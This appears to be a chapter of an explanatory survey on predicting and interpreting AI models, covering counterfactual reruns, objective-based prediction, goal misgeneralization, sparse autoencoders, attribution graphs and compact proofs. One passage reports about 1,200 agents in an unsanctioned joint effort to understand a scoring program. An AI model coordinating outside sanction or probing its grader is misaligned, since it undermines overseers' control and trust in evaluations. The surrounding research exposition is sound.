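Attribution of this kind requires a simulator that people have reason to trust, a clear account of the world without the cause, and enough runs to estimate the event's probability in both cases. Some of these conditions are much easier to meet for an AI model than for the weather.

A neural network can be simulated more accurately than the climate. A copy of its weights is the system itself, so there is no model error if the copy runs with the same software settings and arithmetic. Each run also takes little compute, so a researcher can often run a prompt through a language model 100,000 times and count how often an outcome occurs, whereas a climate scientist with a hundred simulations has too few to count 1-in-1,000-year events and has to extrapolate with a fitted curve.

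Suppose a language model refuses a request in 400 of 1,000 runs, but in only 100 of 1,000 when the researcher deletes one sentence from the prompt. The formulas give a probability of necessity of 0.75 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.33 for that sentence. But the assumption that the cause never prevents the event is much less plausible here. Warming seldom prevents a heatwave, whereas an extra sentence might cause a refusal in some runs and prevent one in others. If it does both, 0.75 is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

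A researcher can check this on a computer, because the software picks each word with pseudorandom numbers and every run can be replayed with the same numbers but without the sentence. If 60 of the 400 refusals still occur, the sentence was necessary for the other 340, or 85 percent. Climate scientists cannot replay the real atmosphere this way. The 85 percent also depends partly on the software, since a different way of turning random numbers into words could leave the totals at 400 and 100 but change which runs end in refusal both with and without the sentence.

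The event and the counterfactual are still as hard to define as they are for heatwaves. Any exact thousand-word text is so improbable that its probability ratio is of little use, so one has to choose a class of texts, such as all refusals. Deleting a sentence to create the counterfactual can leave a prompt that no user would write. If one changes the income on a loan application from $30,000 to $300,000 but leaves the job title as "cashier", the model's answer may reflect the odd combination more than the income.

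Reruns are even harder when a model acts in the world. Replaying an agent that reads live web pages and negotiates with other agents requires copies of those pages and agents. Markets are an extreme case, since nobody could rerun the stock market crash of May 2010 with one trader removed.

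## Explaining systems by their objectives

Some questions about a system can be answered from its objective, without rerunning it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict that the room will be at about 20 °C tonight without knowing how the device works or what the weather will do. The prediction follows from the thermostat's objective, since its makers designed it to keep the room near the set temperature. The prediction fails if the heater is too weak for a very cold night.

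### Goals, surroundings and inner steps

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that an observer can often predict a well-adapted system from its goal and its surroundings, with few assumptions about its inner workings. His example was an ant crossing a beach, whose path looks complicated mostly because the ant has to go around obstacles on its way home. Designers of market rules use the same approach when they reason from traders' incentives. Simon added that a system's inner workings affect its behavior when a task strains it. For example, a motor under a light load turns at the speed its user chose, but under a heavy load its speed also depends on whichever part limits its power.

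The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, he held that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels:

- The *computational* level is what problem the system solves, and why.
- The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the problem and by what procedure it solves it.
- The *implementational* level is the physical material that carries out the procedure.

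Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, because a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. Someone who knows that it adds can predict the total for any basket without knowing whether the machine uses decimal or binary numbers, or whether it is built from gears or chips.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances for predicting a system, which he illustrated with a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume the system will work as its designer intended. From the *intentional stance*, they treat it as if it had beliefs and desires, work out which ones it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them.

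### Predicting a chess program

An amateur sits down against a strong chess program. An observer who can't name the program's next move can still predict that it will win. Chess players put a number on such predictions with Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of past games:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the score counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A player with an 800-point advantage has an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula uses no information about how either player chooses moves.

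A typical chess position offers around 35 legal moves. Anyone who could predict a chess program's move in every position could play as well as the program by making those moves. An observer who plays worse than the program therefore can't foresee all its moves, but can still be almost certain that it will win.

A chess program's win against an amateur is a coarse-grained outcome that covers a vast number of different games, and it is much less sensitive to detail than the result of a calculation in rule 110. If the amateur moves a knight instead of a bishop, the program calculates a different reply and still wins. The program's optimization cancels out most of the disturbances that would otherwise make the outcome hard to predict.

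Knowing the program's objective does little to help an observer predict the moves by which it will win, except where one move is much better than the rest. If the amateur has just captured the program's queen and the program can safely recapture, the observer can predict that it will. The objective is also less useful for predicting the result when the opponent is nearly as strong as the program. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, 839 of the thousand games were draws.

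### Deriving a language model's errors

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a language model's basic objective, next-word prediction, to predict where such models would make mistakes. They expected models to be less accurate on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and less accurate when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They expected unlikely inputs to reduce accuracy too, but by less than unlikely answers.

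They tested these predictions on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One was decoding a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "come" becomes "pbzr" and "code" becomes "pbqr". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. Their reason for expecting that it would matter comes from Bayes' theorem:

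P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every wrong answer. A network estimates it imperfectly, so several candidates remain possible and the more common text gets an advantage. Suppose the coded message fits "if they don't code, so be it" nine times better than "if they don't come, so be it", but the second sentence is 50 times more common. The wrong answer then scores higher, by 50 to 9.

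McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers. They replaced some words with odd ones of the same length to make a less likely set, then shuffled the words of those sentences to make an unlikely set. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded the 13-place cipher, it got 51 percent of the likely sentences right and 13 percent of the unlikely ones. Its mistakes also tended to be the kind the theory predicts. For example, when the correct answer ended "a bridge of their owl", it produced "a bridge of their own".

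The rarity of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 76 percent of sentences encoded with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar made famous, but only 2 percent of those encoded with a shift of 2. It put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. Both orders are common for numbers. There it scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so sorting backward is probably not harder in itself.

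### Models trained to reason

These results come from 2023, before developers began training models specifically to reason. Researchers have since tested whether the pattern still holds when a model works through a problem in steps.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, prompted GPT-4 to decode single words one letter at a time. Its accuracy still ranged from 26 percent for nonsense strings to 70 percent for common words. When they posed the same problem with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was almost always right, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

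McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the 2023 tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason. o1 did much better, especially on rare tasks, but it still did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely one. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o, which wrote out its steps when decoding.

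| Test | Model | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, answering directly | 51% | 13% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | GPT-4, working letter by letter | 70% | 26% |
| McCoy and colleagues, 2024 | o1 | 92% | 47% |
| Musawi and Lu, shift of 3 | GPT-4o | 100% | 28% |

The tests used different material, so only the comparison within each row is reliable. Tasks can also differ in difficulty without a clear difference in accuracy. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, it was right 99.9 percent of the time but produced far more tokens than when it used the first letters.

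Later tests used problems whose wording conflicts with familiar patterns. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model trained by rewarding good results fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent accuracy when problems changed a familiar rule. One such change put addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compared 11 models on well-known puzzles and slightly altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, and prompts that called for more careful reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

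None of these figures is a lasting limit. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem, and describes the scientific interpretation of such models as unsettled. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, so a better model doesn't refute them. But as accuracy approaches 100 percent, their claim predicts fewer visible errors.

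Training for reasoning should have its own effects on a model's writing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that it rewards correct answers but not clear ones, while limited space favors dense text. They compared nine recent models with human writers. All nine used rare word combinations more often than the human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects to verbs that normally describe people or animals, as in "this asymmetry bites". Among versions of Olmo, an earlier release of the Allen Institute's model family, the differences from ordinary paraphrases were larger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the basic model, and largest in the one trained to reason.

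Clark and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty for length, and it shifted toward the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, even for constructions the training had not covered. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish that commercial models acquired their style in the same way. The style can also become less pronounced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

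### What the objective implies about the inside

Sometimes we can also predict from a network's objective what information it must hold. Imagine someone who repeatedly tosses one of two coins and calls out the results. One coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and before each new toss there is a 10 percent chance that the person swaps coins. To predict the next call as well as possible, a listener has to keep track of the probability that the person is using the first coin. This probability starts at 50 percent, rises to 80 percent after one head and reaches about 92 percent after two.

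Researchers looked for such probabilities in transformers, the type of network behind most language models (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). They trained the networks to predict sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor's beliefs about that process consist of three probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over many sequences, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

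The researchers calculated this fractal in advance. They then recorded the numbers inside a trained network at every position in its input and found weighted sums that turned these numbers into points in a plane. The points closely reproduced the fractal, although training had scored the network only on its predictions. This goes further than the chess example, because the objective let the researchers predict an internal structure as well as an outcome. The result still doesn't show the steps by which the network updates its beliefs. The calculation also required a complete description of the process that generated the sequences, which nobody has for human writing.

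### How close the system is to its optimum

Reasoning from an objective works best when the system is nearly as good as it could be, so the method's success with the cipher errors is surprising. A perfect next-word predictor would decode every message correctly, so the objective alone gives no reason to expect errors. McCoy and colleagues also had to assume that the network falls short and that it falls back on common text when it does. The errors therefore reveal something about the network's internal workings, as straining the motor did in Simon's example.

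Even with that assumption, they could predict only the direction of the effects and had to measure the figures of 51 and 13 percent. They also couldn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in the web text they examined. More broadly, Keller and Eisenmann point out that people know a language model's objective, architecture and often its training data, yet many of its capabilities came as a surprise. A simple objective can require complicated behavior, much as survival and reproduction have led animals to defend territories and form social bonds.

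Some features serve no objective at all. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces beneath its domes. Spandrels are an unavoidable by-product of setting a dome on round arches, though mosaics fill these so well that the building can seem to have been planned around them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait and, whenever one story failed, replacing it with another. McCoy and colleagues cite this critique as a reason not to expect an objective to explain everything about a language model. The length-penalty experiment may have produced a spandrel, since the model's bias toward brevity spread to constructions that training had never rewarded.

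### Whether anyone knows the objective

AlphaZero's designers wrote its objective into its code. A recent language model is trained on several objectives, including predicting the next word, getting high ratings from people and solving problems correctly, and outsiders rarely know how much each contributed. They may have to infer an objective from behavior, but inferring one is too easy because almost any behavior fits some objective, such as one that scores 1 if the system does exactly what it did and 0 otherwise. Dennett noted that one could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is in the best possible place. That description is useless because everyone already knew that the lectern wouldn't move.

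The cellular automaton Rule 30 achieves the objective of making every row follow from the one above it by the rule table. That objective is short, but predicting a distant cell from it still requires running the rule. To explain a system, an objective therefore has to rule out some behavior in advance and make the system's behavior predictable with less work than running it takes.

One way to test whether a system has an objective is to look for contradictions in its choices. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking of the three fits its answers. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many two-way choices and found that more capable models answered more consistently. That consistency may not extend to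 what a model does as an agent, though.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposed a measure closer to Dennett's idea. The measure scores a system by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it pursues a given objective than by assuming it acts at random.

An inferred objective can compress a great deal of behavior. In August 2026, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had taken part in an unsanctioned joint effort (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and METR concluded that the aim was to understand how a scoring program worked, an objective that accounts for much of the record.

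### When conditions differ from training

Someone who knows a system's training objective exactly can still predict its behavior wrongly. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

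This is *goal misgeneralization*: the system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them toward something other than its training objective. Two objectives fitted the training levels equally well:

- R gives 1 point when the agent first gets the coin.
- R′ gives 1 point when the agent first reaches the right-hand end.

On every training level, an agent that satisfied one objective also satisfied the other, so no amount of evidence from those levels could distinguish the two. An observer who reasoned from objective R would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin wherever it was.

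Evidence from new levels can also mislead by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. When DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent went to the coin wherever they put it, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

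## What interpretability leaves unexplained in neural networks

Researchers can test a CoinRun agent on new levels to find out whether it seeks the coin or runs to the right-hand end. They can also examine the computations inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Its explanations are still incomplete, and researchers who have measured the unexplained part disagree about whether it has a short explanation.

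### Splitting activity into features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called *activations*. A single unit, or *neuron*, is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts.

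A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It contains a long list of *features*, each a fixed pattern of activity, and rebuilds any activation x from a few of them:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ + e

Here b is a fixed starting point, dᵢ is the pattern of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and e is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the patterns to keep e small while leaving nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

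Suppose the activation at one word is (2.1, 1.0, 0.9). The list includes a "French" feature with the pattern (1, 0, 0) and a "food" feature with the pattern (0, 0.7, 0.7). Twice the French pattern plus 1.4 times the food pattern gives (2, 0.98, 0.98). The residual, (0.1, 0.02, −0.08), is the part of the activation that the two features do not explain.

### A power law with a constant

In 2024 a team at OpenAI measured how this error changes as the list of features grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their largest SAE had 16 million features. They scored the error relative to always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The scores fitted this formula:

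error = A × n^(−α) + B

The number of features is n. A, α and B depend on k, the number of features that may be active at once. For k = 50, the fitted values are about 1.68 for A, 0.18 for α and 0.19 for B, which gives:

| Features | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
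| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Doubling the number of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes about 12 percent of the part of its reconstruction error that shrinks with more features, and none of the constant part. Gao and colleagues were not sure the error should have a constant part, but suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, such as noise, that an SAE can hardly learn.

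How serious the error looks depends on the comparison. "Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction preserved 98.2 percent of the performance the model would have lost if those activations had been set to zero. But zeros damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The paper's preferred measure is the amount of computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction, which was about 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

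### What the error consists of

Researchers often call the part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct *dark matter*. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) tested how well this residual can be predicted from weighted sums of the numbers in the original activation. They used about 247,000 activations and existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. Depending on the SAE, these sums accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the residual and 70 to 95 percent of the variation in its size.

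They divided the error into three parts:

- *Absent features* are patterns that a larger SAE would be expected to learn.
- *Linear error* is error that weighted sums can predict but that would remain even in very large SAEs.
- *Nonlinear error* is whatever the weighted sums can't predict.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same across sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of very different sizes. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error alone, the features were harder to interpret and the reconstruction was worse than for the linear part. The nonlinear error also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. The boundary between absent features and linear error is less certain, because it depends on extrapolating the observed trends to SAEs that nobody has trained.

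### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE describes a network's activity at one place, but to follow a computation, researchers also need to know how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons that process each position separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each transcoder feature reads the model's state at one layer and helps reproduce the neurons' output in that layer and all later ones. The transcoder and the original attention layers form a *replacement model*.

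| Original model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-layer test model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

For an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of test cases. The test was harder than everyday text because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

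To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between its output and the original model's at each layer and position. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. An *attribution graph* then shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The graph includes the added differences as *error nodes*, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. The corrected model matches the original exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

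Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because changing it had the effect the graph predicted.

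Researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and by the researchers' own account even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent computation the method cannot interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, which leaves other gaps. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph showed how the model produced the letter "B" but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

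Even a replacement with a small error can compute the right output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

### Circuits without an error term

Some recent work avoids reconstruction altogether by using the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their average values. They scored the result as follows:

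faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything fixed) / (score of full model − score with everything fixed)

The "score" is how strongly the model favors the correct verb over the wrong one. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1.

Earlier researchers had concluded that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Much of the difference arose because they had counted a layer's outputs, which mix its neurons' values together, instead of the neurons themselves. Counting the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method eliminated the remaining difference.

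The neuron circuit has no reconstruction error, but it covers only one choice in sentences built from a few templates, and someone still has to work out what each of its 200 neurons does.

A small circuit also isn't necessarily the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a sequence, for instance to continue "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections found for one band also worked on the others, so the differences don't necessarily mean that the models use different mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99 percent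 of the circuits' performance.

When two teams publish contradictory explanations of one network, their different circuits may describe the same computation. The scoring method also affects how accurate a circuit appears. Many studies keep every connection leading out of a chosen component, including those the search did not select. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

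### Four readings of the residual

Nobody has established why sparse autoencoder (SAE) error levels off at a constant, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey. The survey also notes that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different quantities. At least four explanations are possible, and each may account for part of the error.

The residual may consist mostly of features that SAEs have not yet learned. If so, larger or better-trained SAEs should shrink it and turn the recovered part into features that people can name. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on about 195,000 medical questions and their answers. These SAEs accounted for 15 to 20 percent more of the variation than general ones and left less linear error. The error can also be reduced without changing the features. *Expander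 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a more careful search for the best combination of features cut it by 15 to 25 percent. But when Engels and colleagues tried a similar search, it barely reduced the nonlinear error.

Another possibility is *a long tail of rare behaviors*. Each missing piece would then be simple, like an entry in a telephone directory, but there would be too many to list in practice. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's earlier work, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. If there is a long tail, error should concentrate in unusual text, fall when SAEs train on that text, and keep shrinking slowly without reaching a floor. The medical result fits this pattern. Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs do worst on the same tokens as small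 ones, but those tokens could be difficult for some reason other than rarity.

The residual may also have *the wrong form for the tool*. An SAE adds up fixed directions, but some language models represent cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. If an SAE can use only one feature at a time for such a circle, 12 evenly spaced directions leave some points 15 degrees from the nearest one, where the squared error is 6.7 percent of the squared radius. With 120 directions, the error is at most 0.07 percent. A tool that could represent circles would need only one angle to locate a point on the circle. If the residual has this kind of structure, a tool that can represent it should remove the residual without needing many more features.

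Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied how the shape of activations affects the performance of 844 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Adding features helped less in layers where the activations were more strongly curved, and curvature predicted results for held-out layers better than depth did. To separate curvature from properties that vary with it in real models, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat data almost without error. Curvature alone accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the error that remained at the largest SAE size tested. They do not claim that this error would persist in an SAE of unlimited size. This caution is justified, since the error for the circle keeps falling as the number of directions grows.

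Finally, the residual may be detail with no shorter description. This would be more plausible if many different methods left the same residual, if no method trained on it found meaningful features, and if removing it changed the model's behavior. The nonlinear error partly fits, since it is hard to learn from and affects predictions. Compact proofs about much smaller networks also have to deal with terms that look like noise. But the history of neuron circuits is a reason not to rely on a few methods. The residual could have a short description that nobody has thought to look for, just as the digits of π look random but can be generated by a short program.

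### Why a constant error isn't irreducibility

Gao and colleagues fitted a constant for the reconstruction error that remains as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) grows, and its value depends on the method. By their formula, it falls from 0.19 to 0.18 when the number of active features rises from 50 to 128. They also point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every direction. Such an SAE would explain nothing, but because it is possible in principle, the constant describes the sizes they studied and is not an absolute limit.

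Even an incompressible residual would not make a network computationally irreducible. A system with a long description, such as a telephone directory, can need only a short computation. The error of an SAE is therefore not evidence for or against premise 3, that large neural networks have no shortcut.

### Testing explanations by prediction

One way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In a *simulatability* test, a person sees an explanation and some examples, then predicts the model's output on new inputs. Because studies with people are expensive, researchers increasingly use a language model as the predictor, or *simulator*.

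In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed that simulators can score well without using the explanations. The models being explained were classifiers, such as one that names a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts they chose, so a simulator that always gave the correct profession would score 0.5.

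Simulators that had seen neither explanations nor examples scored above 0.7 on several data sets. Such a simulator must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, even if it agreed with the classifier on every text the classifier got right. Explanations usually raised the scores only slightly. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

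Researchers had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator would need the explanation. Poché and colleagues then tested a fake explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It outscored every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

The explanations may still have contained useful information, because a simulator may ignore such information when it can solve the task itself. Explanations helped most on the difficult task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on the classifier's errors and always including a fake explanation of this kind for comparison.

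A prediction test is harder to pass on general knowledge alone if researchers change the model's internal activity. Anyone who knows American geography can guess that the model will answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas. To predict that it will answer "Sacramento" after the swap, one has to know which features the researchers swapped and what those features do.

### How complete interpretability can be

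In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published an essay arguing that the search for mechanisms inside neural networks was misguided. They argued that complex systems rarely reduce to a few simple parts, and that people study weather or minds mostly through higher-level patterns. They doubted that anyone could describe a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They also pointed to years of disappointing results and recommended starting with how a whole network represents a concept such as honesty.

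The essay's argument from size resembles the one that Suzuki and Wang make precise. Both arguments count against a complete account that one person could hold in mind, but not against a short, correct account of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Engels, described a pragmatic program. They had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where they could measure progress. They favored trying simple methods first and using complicated ones only when those did better. On this view, a large unexplained residual is acceptable if the method still does its job, such as detecting a particular kind of bad behavior.

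The same month, Leo Gao, who had led the GPT-4 study, defended the ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that the field was making measurable progress toward circuits that are both simpler and more faithful. One example was his team's work on networks trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits much smaller. That work doesn't yet show that the same is possible for a large commercial model, which isn't trained to be easy to interpret.

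How much the residual matters depends on what someone needs to know. A developer who wants to fix one mistake can often ignore whatever plays no part in it, but someone who wants to certify that a model contains no hidden harmful behavior can't ignore any of the residual, because the behavior might be in the part that the features leave out. The scrambled request for malware is a small example, since the graph was least informative on the kind of unusual input that an attacker would choose.

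## Calculating a network's behavior without running it

Certifying that a network is accurate, or that it almost never does something harmful, requires a claim about all the inputs it might receive. People usually run the network on a large sample of inputs and count its errors or harmful outputs. If someone can calculate the answer from the weights with much less computation, there is a shortcut for that question. Researchers have found such shortcuts for tiny trained networks and for wide networks with random weights.

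### Proofs that use the mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Running the networks on every input proves that figure, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

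The network picks the largest number in its input using a single attention layer, which gives larger numbers more weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. If the input contains 40, 39 and two much smaller numbers, the 40 gets about 77 percent of the weight and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. The layer copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network's answer is 40.

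Someone who knows this can cover many inputs with one check. For example, because attention computes a weighted average, the network gets the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39 right if it gets both the sequences containing only 40, 39 and 12 and those containing only 40, 39 and 7 right. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. A shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as one case. When a proof leaves out a detail, its author has to assume that the detail reduces the network's accuracy as much as it possibly could.

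| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two parts of the network | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. These networks therefore have a large shortcut to a good lower limit on their accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser limits. Among proofs of one type, the limits were tighter for networks that matched the assumed mechanism more closely, so a proof's tightness also indicates how faithfully the explanation describes the network.

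### Errors that nobody can rule out

The shortest proofs fail because the small parts they leave out could add up to a large error. The attention weights come from a table of scores for every pair of numbers. The table is the product of four matrices, and one pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the whole table with that pattern does little harm, but computing the table takes work that a short proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore simplified each of the four matrices separately. They had to allow for the worst way in which the four omitted parts might combine, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

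A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10 or less, but a bound that assumes nothing about the signs has to allow for 100. The gap between the two widens with each further multiplication. Gross and colleagues call these errors *structureless* and suspect there is often no short, readable reason why they don't build up. The residual that sparse autoencoders leave might cause the same problem in larger networks.

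The networks in this study have one layer and perform a toy task. A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studies networks that learn an operation from abstract algebra and reports structure that earlier explanations had missed. These networks still have only one hidden layer.

Gross and colleagues suggested getting around structureless errors by giving up worst-case proof and assuming that errors combine in a typical way. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has built its research program on that idea.

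### The matching sampling principle

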